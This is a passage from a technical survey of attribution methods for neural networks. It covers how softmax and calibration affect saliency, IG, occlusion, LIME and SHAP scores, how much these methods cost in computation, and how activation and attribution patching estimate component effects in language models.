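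For IG, the softmax factor also determines how much each part of the path counts. Miglani and colleagues, whose experiments explained logits, point out that explaining the probability instead can reduce or increase the influence of the late part, where the logit has levelled off. The late gradients get almost no weight if the probability approaches 1 there, because the factor is close to zero, and they get the most weight if it settles near 0.5, where the factor is largest. A network with 1,000 classes that starts from a probability of 0.001 has a factor of only about 0.001 at the baseline, so if its probability settles near 0.5, the late part can count far more than the early part.

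### Comparisons, rankings and averages

The shrinkage makes it unsafe to compare the size of probability scores across inputs. If an analyst averages absolute scores over many photographs to see which features matter in general, the result depends mostly on the photographs the model was unsure about. A fixed threshold for calling a feature important is unreliable for the same reason.

If there are only two classes, patches removed one at a time from an input rank in the same order whether they are scored by the drop in probability or the drop in logit difference. This is because the probability always rises with the logit difference. For gradients, using the probability instead of the logit difference multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, p(1 − p), which disappears when software rescales the heatmap to fill its colour range.

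Ranking patches by their signed occlusion scores gives the same order in log-odds and in probability, but ranking them by absolute value can give different orders. At log-odds of 2, removing a patch that contributes +3 to the log-odds lowers the probability by 0.61, while removing one that contributes −4 raises it by only 0.12. The negative patch therefore ranks first by absolute change in log-odds but second by absolute change in probability.

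The softmax can also make independent evidence look redundant. Suppose two patches each add 5 to log-odds that would otherwise be zero. Removing either one lowers the probability by only 0.007, but removing both lowers it by 0.5. An analyst who compared these drops would conclude that the patches can substitute for each other. In log-odds, the effects add up, since removing either patch lowers the score by 5 and removing both lowers it by 10.

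LIME and SHAP can rank features differently for probabilities and for log-odds, even with two classes, because they average over many combinations of features. Consider patches A, B and C, with these log-odds:

| Visible patches | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.998 |
| B and C | 8 | 0.9997 |

With three features, the difference between the SHAP scores of A and B is the average of two comparisons, one without C and one with it. In log-odds, A adds 1 more than B without C and 2 less with C, so B's score is higher by 0.5. In probabilities, A adds 0.231 more than B without C and only 0.002 less with C, so A's score is higher by 0.11. LIME's regression gives the same differences if it weights all combinations equally. Averaging probabilities gives most weight to the combinations that leave the model undecided, and these may be images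 with most of their content missing.

With more than two classes, the ranking can also depend on whether the analyst explains the probability or the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the probability for any number of classes. It can be written as

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × [∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ × ∂Sⱼ/∂xᵢ]

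The sum runs over all classes, so a feature affects the probability only to the extent that it moves the chosen class's logit differently from the others. With the earlier logits of 4 for "Pomeranian", 2 for "tennis ball" and 0 for "car", covering some grass, which tends to appear with both dogs and balls, might lower the logits of "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball" by 2 each. Covering the dog's ear might lower only the "Pomeranian" logit, by 1. The grass then matters twice as much as the ear when measured by the logit, but half as much when measured by the probability, which drops by 0.08 for the grass and 0.16 for the ear.

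### Which output to explain

An analyst can avoid the shrinkage by explaining the logit. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *GAUGE*, a classifier that handles incomplete inputs by giving less attention to parts with low gradient-based scores. They rejected the log-probability because its gradient vanishes for confident predictions. The factor for the log-probability is 1 − p, which is only 0.01 at p = 0.99.

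The leave-one-out score of Li and colleagues, which divides the change in log-probability by the original log-probability, has the opposite problem. The same evidence scores higher when the model is more confident. Evidence worth 4 units of log-odds scores about 16 when the original log-odds are 2 and about 54 when they are 10.

Logits have a different problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. One can therefore add any function g(x) of the input to every logit without changing a single probability:

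exp(S_c + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(S_c) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. If g is 50 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, the altered network makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every image, but a saliency map of any logit shows a bright spot in that corner. Occlusion has the same problem, since blacking out that pixel lowers every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same objection to tests that remove pixels and record the change in the logit, and recommend recording the probability or the accuracy instead.

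Neither paper shows how large such shared shifts are in ordinary networks. Lerma and Lucas warn that two training runs could produce equivalent models with very different logit gradients. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't penalise a shared shift, but it also doesn't push the last layer to learn one. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target, and these derivatives add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the last layer's weights, summed over the classes, at their initial values. The layers below can still change how the sum of the logits responds to the image, so this limits the problem without removing it.

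Srinivas and Fleuret offer another explanation for why logit maps usually look sensible. A classifier's logits also define an implicit model of the images, in which exp(S_c) is proportional to how likely an image is to occur with class c. The logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. To test this explanation, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so that its implicit model better matched the real images. They report that its gradients became more structured and explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 percent. If they are right, a logit map for "Pomeranian" could highlight fur that is just as typical of other dogs, which would do little to explain why the network chose this breed.

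The log-odds avoid both problems. With any number of classes, they are

L_c = log[p_c / (1 − p_c)] = S_c − log Σ exp(Sⱼ), summed over the other classes j ≠ c

Adding g to every logit adds g to both terms, so it cancels. The gradient is

∂L_c/∂xᵢ = ∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σ qⱼ × ∂Sⱼ/∂xᵢ, with qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p_c)

where qⱼ is the share of the remaining probability that goes to rival class j. These shares add up to 1 however confident the model is, so no factor shrinks the gradient to zero. In the Pomeranian example they are 0.88 for "tennis ball" and 0.12 for "car".

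| Output to explain | Scores shrink as p approaches 1 | Scores change with a shared shift | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Yes | No | Effect on the stated confidence |
| Log-probability | Yes | No | Effect on the training loss |
| Logit | No | Yes | Comparison with the other outputs only |
| Logit difference | No | No | Why this class and not one particular rival |
| Log-odds | No | No | Evidence for the class against all others |

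The logit difference equals the log-odds when there are only two classes. When there are more, it ignores every class except the two being compared. This suits the question of why the network answered "Pomeranian" and not "tennis ball", but it can miss a patch that lowers the logit for "car".

The probability gradient equals p(1 − p) times the log-odds gradient for any number of classes, so the two rank the features of one input identically. Occluding one patch at a time also gives the same ranking whether the score is the probability or the log-odds. Log-odds mainly help with comparisons across inputs and with methods that combine many altered inputs or points on a path.

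Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods whose gradients easily vanish, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for path methods such as IG. They also tried log-probabilities. For Grad-CAM, the maps looked almost the same as with probabilities, because the two gradients differ only by the factor 1/p, which is constant for a given image. The choice mattered for a variant of Grad-CAM that adds up gradients along a path, because p varies along the path. Log-odds would suit both types of method, since their gradients don't vanish and they don't depend on the shift shared by all the logits.

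Log-odds also have drawbacks. A fall from 10 to 6 counts as much as a fall from 2 to −2, although only the second changes the decision. A user who cares whether a loan application crosses a threshold may therefore prefer the probability. Log-odds computed from probabilities are also sensitive to rounding. A service that returns probabilities to four decimals gives 1.0000 for log-odds of 10, so the log-odds can't be recovered. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to 1 when the log-odds are above about 17, so it is better to compute log-odds directly from the logits.

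If one attribution method explains logits and another explains probabilities, differences between their maps may come from the outputs rather than the methods. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists the choice of output among the confounding factors that make evaluations of attribution methods unreliable.

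### Confidence when words are missing

All these outputs come from the same logits, so a different formula can't help if the logits barely change when evidence is removed. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) cites an earlier finding from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng et al., 2018) that language models stayed highly confident on texts reduced to a few meaningless words. If a model remains confident when most of a sentence is removed, the small change caused by removing one word is a poor measure of that word's importance. Feng and colleagues concluded that explanations should not rely on the model's confidence.

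An obvious remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy. In a calibrated model, 80 percent of the predictions made with 80 percent confidence are correct. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

p_c = exp(S_c/T) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A value above 1 makes the model less confident. T doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted class stays the same.

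Wallace and colleagues tried temperature scaling with leave-one-out and saw no improvement when they inspected the maps. They explain that it lowers the model's confidence both for full sentences and for sentences with a word missing, so the influential words are no easier to identify. A stronger reason applies to their main task, sorting film reviews into positive and negative. With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, which can change how far apart the leave-one-out scores are but not the order in which they rank the words.

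They proposed a different measure of confidence. Their method stores the network's internal representation of every training example at each layer. For a new sentence, it finds the 75 most similar training examples per layer and computes the share that belongs to the predicted class, which they call conformity. A word's score is the drop in conformity when the word is removed. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, at 86.6 percent on film reviews compared with 86.7 percent for the LSTM.

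The conformity method was more selective. In sentences averaging about 20 words, it highlighted an average of 3.65 words, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for the gradient. Wallace and colleagues also made 66 positive reviews with phrases such as "terribly impressive" and used each method to rank the words from most negative (1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 by the gradient, 1.68 by ordinary leave-one-out and 7.9 by conformity.

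They attribute the low ranks to the confidence-based methods' failure to consider context. But the original classifier may have treated "terribly" as negative, in which case those ranks are correct and the conformity scores hide a flaw in the model. The conformity scores also explain the prediction of a nearest-neighbour method that the original classifier doesn't use. Redundancy remains a problem too. When a review expressed its opinion in several ways, removing one word hardly changed the neighbours, and sometimes no word got a high score.

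### When one temperature helps

Results for images are more favourable to calibration. *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) compared attribution maps before and after calibration for several convolutional networks on three sets of photographs. The networks were calibrated with temperature scaling and with a more flexible method that can also change the predicted class. For one network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.04.

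In tests by Scafarto and colleagues, calibration changed the maps of every method, but it most helped two perturbation-based methods, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the class probability as much as possible. When the researchers removed pixels in order of importance, the probability fell faster with the calibrated maps of these two methods. Saliency maps and IG improved only slightly. The researchers did not test LIME or SHAP.

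More classes leave more room for an effect. Temperature scaling changes how much each rival counts, so with three or more classes it can reverse a ranking. Take the logits of 4, 2 and 0 again. Suppose that covering patch A raises "tennis ball" from 2 to 3, and covering patch B raises "car" from 0 to 2.5. The drops in the probability of "Pomeranian" are:

| Temperature | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
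| 1 | 0.145 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.122 |

At the higher temperature, weak rivals such as "car" keep more of the probability, so changes in their logits matter more.

Meaningful Perturbation may also benefit from calibration for another reason. It minimises the sum of the class probability and penalties for large or ragged masks. For an overconfident network, the factor p(1 − p) makes the probability almost flat, so the penalties initially have more influence on the search. A higher temperature restores the balance, much as smaller penalties would. Scafarto and colleagues had not tuned the method's optimisation settings, and they suggest calibration when tuning isn't feasible. However, when they tried a range of temperatures on two networks, the maps did best in the removal test at the calibrated temperature, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from softer probabilities alone.

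### ReCalX and its separate temperatures

Ordinary temperature scaling uses complete inputs, while LIME and SHAP mostly query the model on inputs with missing features. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, therefore propose ReCalX, which fits a different temperature for each level of perturbation:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 100 percent of features blanked into equal bins. Decker and colleagues found little further gain beyond ten.
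2. For each bin, blank that share of the features in held-out examples. They used 200 examples with ten altered copies each.
3. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on those copies.
4. When computing an explanation, divide the logits of each altered input by the temperature for its bin.

Unlike MCal, ReCalX doesn't correct a drift towards particular classes. But it needs only one number per bin, so it is easier to fit when there are many classes.

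Decker and colleagues measured calibration error by comparing how often each class is correct with the model's stated probabilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when calibration is perfect. The table shows the largest error at any level of perturbation for four ImageNet classifiers, with zero as the fill value. SigLIP is a model that matches images to text descriptions.

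| Network | Original | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A single temperature helped three of these networks but made the transformer worse. On tabular data, it increased the largest error in seven of eight cases. This can happen if a model is slightly underconfident on complete inputs but overconfident on altered ones, because the temperature that corrects the underconfidence increases the overconfidence. The error usually grew as more features were missing, but for ResNet50 it was largest when few were missing, so no single temperature can be right for every number of missing features.

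### What calibration error does to importance scores

Decker and colleagues also prove how poor calibration distorts a measure of global importance. They define the predictive power v(T) of a set of features T as the reduction in the model's average loss when it sees those features instead of a fully blanked input. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Their theorem splits this quantity into three terms:

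v(T) = baseline bias + information − calibration error

- The baseline bias is the KL divergence between the actual frequencies of the classes and the model's output for a fully blanked input.
- The information is the mutual information between the correct class and the model's output when it sees only T. It measures how much that output reduces uncertainty about the class.
- The calibration error is that of the model when it sees only T.

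If the model is perfectly calibrated at every level of masking, a perturbation score reflects only the information in the masked features. This is simplest with a fixed fill such as zero, because a blurred image still contains some of the original information.

Suppose, for example, that two classes are equally common, and that the model correctly gives each a probability of 50 percent when every feature is blank. With one feature visible, the model is right 80 percent of the time. If its confidence is also 80 percent, the feature's predictive power is 0.19, which equals the information in the model's output. If its confidence is 99 percent, the calibration error is 0.43 and the predictive power is 0.19 − 0.43 = −0.24, so the feature appears harmful although it is informative. An error of 0.43 is close to the largest that Decker and colleagues found for ResNet50.

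To test whether recalibration improves rankings, researchers averaged SHAP scores over 1,000 examples, removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the model without them. On an electricity data set, removing the three features ranked highest by ReCalX increased the loss by 33 percent, compared with 24 percent for the three ranked highest by the original scores. This shows that ReCalX found features more useful for the task. Like other tests that retrain the model, this one provides weaker evidence about the original model.

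ReCalX also made the maps of LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature removal more stable under tiny changes to the image. Average sensitivity fell by 3 to 23 percent across all 24 combinations of network, method and fill value.

### The bound for single explanations

Calibration is a property of a model over many inputs, so it doesn't directly determine whether one explanation is right. Decker and colleagues give a bound that is meant to connect the two. Let φ be the scores for one input, and φ* the scores that the model would have produced if it were perfectly calibrated at every level. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

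(1/d) × ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2E + √[8 log(1/δ)]

where d is the number of features and E the largest calibration error over all sets of blanked features.

The second term makes this bound uninformative in practice. At δ = 0.05, that term is about 4.9, whatever the calibration error. SHAP scores for a probability always lie between −1 and 1, so two sets of scores can't differ by more than 4 in mean square. With the errors measured for ResNet50, recalibration lowers the bound only from 5.7 to 4.9, both above 4. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the bound falls below 4 only if δ is above 0.135.

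For SHAP, a bound on the average over inputs is more useful. The mean squared difference is at most 2E, because by Pinsker's inequality the squared error in a class's probability is at most half the KL divergence. For ResNet50, recalibration lowers this bound from 0.84 to 0.026, which corresponds to lowering the root-mean-square error per feature from 0.91 to 0.16. But if 50 patches share a total of 1, their average score is only 0.02, so even the lower bound allows errors much larger than a typical score.

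### What recalibration can't fix

The conflicting results on calibration come partly from the methods each group tested. Wallace and colleagues removed one word at a time, so each altered sentence was missing about the same share of words. ReCalX would use the same temperature for all of these sentences, so with two classes it too would leave the ranking unchanged. Separate temperatures matter for LIME and SHAP because they compare inputs with very different amounts missing.

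Revealing a feature reduces the share of blanked features, which can move the input into a bin with a different temperature. If the log-odds stay at 4 but the temperature drops from 2 to 1, the probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. SHAP attributes this rise to the feature just revealed, even if the model doesn't use that feature.

Recalibration also changes what the scores describe. Decker and colleagues require that it preserve the predicted class and the information in the model's output, so that the explanation still reflects what the original model learned. But if a bank's software acts on the original probabilities, an explanation of its decisions has to use them, even if they are overconfident. The recalibrated scores are better for someone who reads a drop of 0.3 as meaning that the class actually became 30 percentage points less likely.

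## Computing cost, and gradients as a cheap estimate of removal effects

Gradient × input estimates how the model's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and one gradient computation gives the estimates for all the features. Measuring these effects directly requires running the model again for each feature, which is usually practical with a few hundred features. But researchers studying a language model's internals may want to score billions of components, and they can't run the model billions of times.

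### Model runs for one photograph

A convenient unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass. In training, a backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, because each layer needs derivatives with respect to both its inputs and its weights. A gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Attribution uses only the derivatives with respect to the inputs, so software that skips the weight derivatives can reduce this to about two. The table is for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It uses the more common figure of three and leaves out the single run on the unaltered photograph.

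| Method | Setting | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map or gradient × input | One gradient | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies | 150 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps | 150 |
| Occlusion | 16-pixel squares, stride 16 | 196 |
| Occlusion | 16-pixel squares, stride 8 | 729 |
| LIME | 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 |
| SHAP | Ten random orders of 196 patches | About 1,950 |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 masks | 4,000 or 8,000 |
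| Occlusion | One pixel at a time | 50,176 |
| SHAP | Exact, 196 patches | About 10⁵⁹ |

The settings for RISE and LIME come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who used 4,000 RISE masks for the VGG16 network, 8,000 for ResNet50, and 1,000 altered copies for LIME. Thousands of masks are still normal for RISE. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000. Sarpong and Commey list the computation for Kernel SHAP as the number of samples times the number of features, which seems too high because each sampled combination takes one run regardless of the number of features. The SHAP figures assume a fixed fill value. Filling the gaps with values from several background examples multiplies the runs, because each combination then needs one run per example.

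Nielsen and colleagues call perturbation-based attribution very computationally intensive because it takes many passes to score every pixel. This is true of occlusion one pixel at a time, which takes more than 300 times as much computation as IG with 50 steps. Occlusion with non-overlapping 16-by-16-pixel squares, however, takes only about a third more than IG. Its map is less detailed, with 196 scores compared with IG's 150,528, but that may be enough for an analyst who only wants to know which part of the picture mattered.

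With fewer features, perturbation methods can take less computation than IG. The COMPAS records have seven features each, so occlusion needs eight runs, including one on the original record. Exact SHAP with a fixed fill needs 2⁷ = 128, still fewer than the 150 for IG. Ancona and colleagues point out that the number of passes in a gradient-based method doesn't depend on the number of features. Doubling the width and height of a photograph makes every run take more computation for both families, but it also raises the number of runs for occlusion with 16-pixel squares from 196 to 784.

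For decision-tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values from the structure of the trees. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree, and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that product is only 80,000, regardless of how many columns the table has.

Published running times are harder to compare. Ancona and colleagues cite a method by Zintgraf and colleagues that could take hours for one image. It replaces each patch with many samples of plausible content, so each patch needs many runs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took around ten minutes to explain an Inception prediction, but under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies. Modern hardware is much faster, so ratios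 of pass counts are a better guide than these times.

### Memory and batching

Computing a gradient takes more memory than a forward pass alone, because the backward pass uses the activations of every layer again and the software has to keep them all. For VGG16 and one photograph, they amount to about 15 million numbers, or 60 megabytes at 32 bits each. Without a backward pass, the software can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. It then has to hold the input and output of only one layer at a time, which takes at most about 26 megabytes.

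This difference is small compared with the network's weights, which take up about 550 megabytes. It matters more for large batches and deep networks, because the memory for a backward pass grows with the number of layers. Checkpointing reduces this memory by keeping the activations of only some layers and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, which adds about one forward pass of computation.

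The squares in occlusion, the masks in RISE and the steps in IG don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends batching and parallel processing for RISE, and coarser masks for tissue slides, which are far larger than ordinary photographs. Batching shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. It also doesn't work for every path method. Guided IG uses the gradients at each step to choose the next one, so it has to run them in sequence.

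### Limited access to the model

Many deployed models are quantised, meaning they store each weight in only 8 or 4 bits. If the software converts the weights back to floating-point numbers before each multiplication, gradients with respect to the input work as usual. If it also rounds the activations, the output changes in tiny jumps and its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Software can ignore the rounding on the backward pass, but it then computes the gradient of a smoother model. The gradients of the original, unquantised model can also be used, though that model may behave slightly differently. Occlusion works on the quantised model directly, though rounding can hide very small effects.

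If a commercial interface returns probabilities but no gradients, the analyst could approximate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. For a colour photograph, this would take 150,528 extra runs, three times as many as occluding one pixel at a time. Coarse occlusion or LIME needs far fewer runs. The interface may also return probabilities for only the most likely answers, so an answer can drop off the list when the analyst removes an important passage.

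If the interface returns only text, the analyst has to repeat each query and count how often the answer stays the same. For an answer that appears about half the time, 100 repetitions estimate its frequency with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of 7. Scoring 200 sentences this way takes about 20,000 queries and can still miss a drop of 10 points. Each query includes nearly the whole prompt, so for a 5,000-token prompt the analyst would pay for about 100 million tokens.

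### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching applies occlusion to the inside of a network. The researcher runs a language model on two similar prompts, replaces one internal activation in one run with its value from the other, and records how the output changes. In an example from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), one prompt names Barcelona and Spain, and the other names Beijing and China. If copying a neuron's activation from the Beijing prompt into the Barcelona prompt makes "Spain" less likely, the neuron helps the model produce that answer.

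The fill value is therefore an activation the model produced, instead of a zero or a grey square. The combination can still be unnatural, because the rest of the network is processing Barcelona.

Each patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each token. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from the gradient:

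estimated change in output = (new activation − old activation) · ∂L/∂(activation)

Here L is the output the researcher measures, such as the log-probability of the correct next word, and the derivative comes from the unpatched run. The formula is gradient × input with a different baseline. Computing it takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes.

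*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the estimate to the connections between components to find circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores every connection and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. The paper compares this method with ACDC, which tests each connection in turn by activation patching.

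Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks: deciding which of two people receives something, completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing a year later than a given one. Edge attribution patching matched these circuits better than ACDC did on two of the tasks and on average across all three.

The estimates were not very accurate. When Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of actual patching in the documentation task, R² was only 0.27, and the gradient overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. When they moved the most extreme connections gradually from the old activation to the new one, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. A method can therefore find the known circuit well even if it predicts the effect of each patch poorly. The known circuits are also an imperfect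 standard, because people found them by hand and may have missed parts.

The choice of L can make the estimate fail completely. Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far patching moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones. It is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so the divergence is at its minimum for the unpatched model. The gradient there is zero, so every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by measuring quantities such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

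### Components that the estimate misses

If attribution patching wrongly gives a component a high score, a researcher can find the error by actually patching that component once. Wrongly low scores are harder to catch because the researcher has no reason to test those components. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of these wrongly low scores.

The gradient can badly underestimate the effect of a removal when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query with each earlier token's key and passes the resulting scores through a softmax, which determines how much information the head takes from each token. The softmax is nearly flat when one token gets almost all the attention. Suppose a key's score relative to the others is 8, so it gets 99.97 percent of the attention, and patching the key lowers the score to −2. Its attention falls to 12 percent, a drop of 88 percentage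 points, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.3 points.

To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimated change in output = Σ (patched attention weight − old attention weight) × ∂L/∂(attention weight)

Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

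GradDrop, their remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. In the example, blocking a layer that carries the whole indirect effect raises the estimate to 1.00. The final score averages the absolute values of the estimates, so effects with opposite signs can no longer cancel:

score = [1/(L − 1)] × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

where L now stands for the number of layers. The cost is L backward passes, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. GradDrop is therefore much more expensive than the correction for attention, though still far cheaper than patching every neuron.

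Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both changes AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by real patching. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every method they tried that relied on patching alone, and AtP\* needed fewer still. Most of the gain for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop recovered some important neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

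AtP\* can still miss components. The researchers therefore patched random groups of the components it had ranked low, and used the results to calculate an upper bound on any effect it had missed. Their tests used only a few sets of prompt pairs, several of which contained just one pair, because finding the true effects of so many components takes a lot of computation.

### Benchmarks and later corrections

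*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. On its circuit-finding test, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep performed best. The attribution methods include edge attribution patching and a version of it by Hanna and colleagues that uses IG to make the circuits more faithful (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

Later work has tried to get better results by modifying the gradients. GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), modifies the backward pass in edge attribution patching. RelP replaces IG and treats some nonlinear parts of the network as constants on the backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on the MIB tasks with Llama 3.1 and found that it worked well for both single neurons and connections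 between large components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by training. The paper also extends the benchmark with smaller components and more tasks. It re-tunes gradient × input and IG instead of reusing published results, which makes the comparison fairer because a new method can otherwise benefit from better tuning.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of the errors. If δ is the change in an activation and g the gradient, the true effect is

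effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching uses only g · δ. For the function x² at x = 3, it predicts that setting x to zero changes the output by −18. The second term adds 9, which gives the correct answer of −9.

Zhang and Wang compute this term with an extra backward pass. They found that it depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole network, and using the activation function's curvature as a correction made the estimates worse.

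A second-order correction uses information from only one point, so it may not help in a flat region. In the saturated attention example, it raises the predicted drop from 0.003 to only 0.02, when the true drop is 0.88. Zhang and Wang therefore also propose a version that divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. With five steps, the predicted drop in the example is 0.95.

The table shows some of their results for attention heads. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects. IG here moves one head at a time.

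| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked only 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

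The corrections worked well on the names task for GPT-2 and Llama but did little for factual recall. IG that moves only one head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, for the same reason that an occlusion score equals an average slope. But on the Pythia task, IG's error was 18.8 percent at about 40 steps, no better than at ten. The remaining error may come from something else, such as numerical precision or a difference in how the experiments measured the true and estimated effects.

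Computing time is also a problem for the correction. Zhang and Wang estimate that IG for single heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with at least 8 billion parameters, while their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. But attribution patching is fast because one backward pass covers all the components, and the correction loses this advantage. By their count, it takes two backward passes per head and prompt, whereas measuring the head's exact effect takes one forward pass. For attention heads, direct patching therefore seems to require less compute and be more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so measuring all of them exactly takes about a thousand forward passes per prompt.

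Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag estimates that are likely to be wrong. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate, and a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Getting the ratio requires computing the term, so flagging saves work only if the next step needs more computation, as the five-step correction does. They also mention Guided-AP, which measures a few effects exactly and learns from them how to correct the other estimates.

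Zhang and Wang compared GIM with plain attribution patching on 13 tasks, and GIM was less accurate on 12 of them. They point out that GIM is designed to find connections that together reproduce the model's behaviour, not to estimate the effect of single heads. As in the results of Syed and colleagues, a method can do well at one of these goals without doing well at the other.

### Fewer runs for long prompts

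Gradients aren't the only way to avoid a separate run for every feature. Kramár and colleagues also tested subsampling, which patches a random set of components in each run and scores each component by comparing averages:

score = average effect when the component is in the set − average effect when it isn't

Every run provides information about every component. If the components don't interact, the expected score is the true effect. The method also works well for averages over many prompts, because each run can use a different prompt. The same formula works for sentences in a long prompt. The method resembles RISE, but subtracting the second average gives an irrelevant feature an expected score of zero.

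Kramár and colleagues also tried patching whole blocks of components and then searching only the blocks with large effects. An analyst could do the same with a prompt by removing whole paragraphs first, then single sentences from the paragraphs with large effects. This search can miss a paragraph that contains two sentences with opposite effects.

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), identifies which parts of a supplied text a language model used for its answer. It removes random sets of sentences and records the log-odds that the model would give the same answer. It then fits a linear model to these results. The method assumes that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fit includes a penalty that sets most sentences' scores to zero. Under this assumption, as few as 32 runs can be enough for a text with many more sentences. The method requires the probability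 of a given answer, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only generated text.

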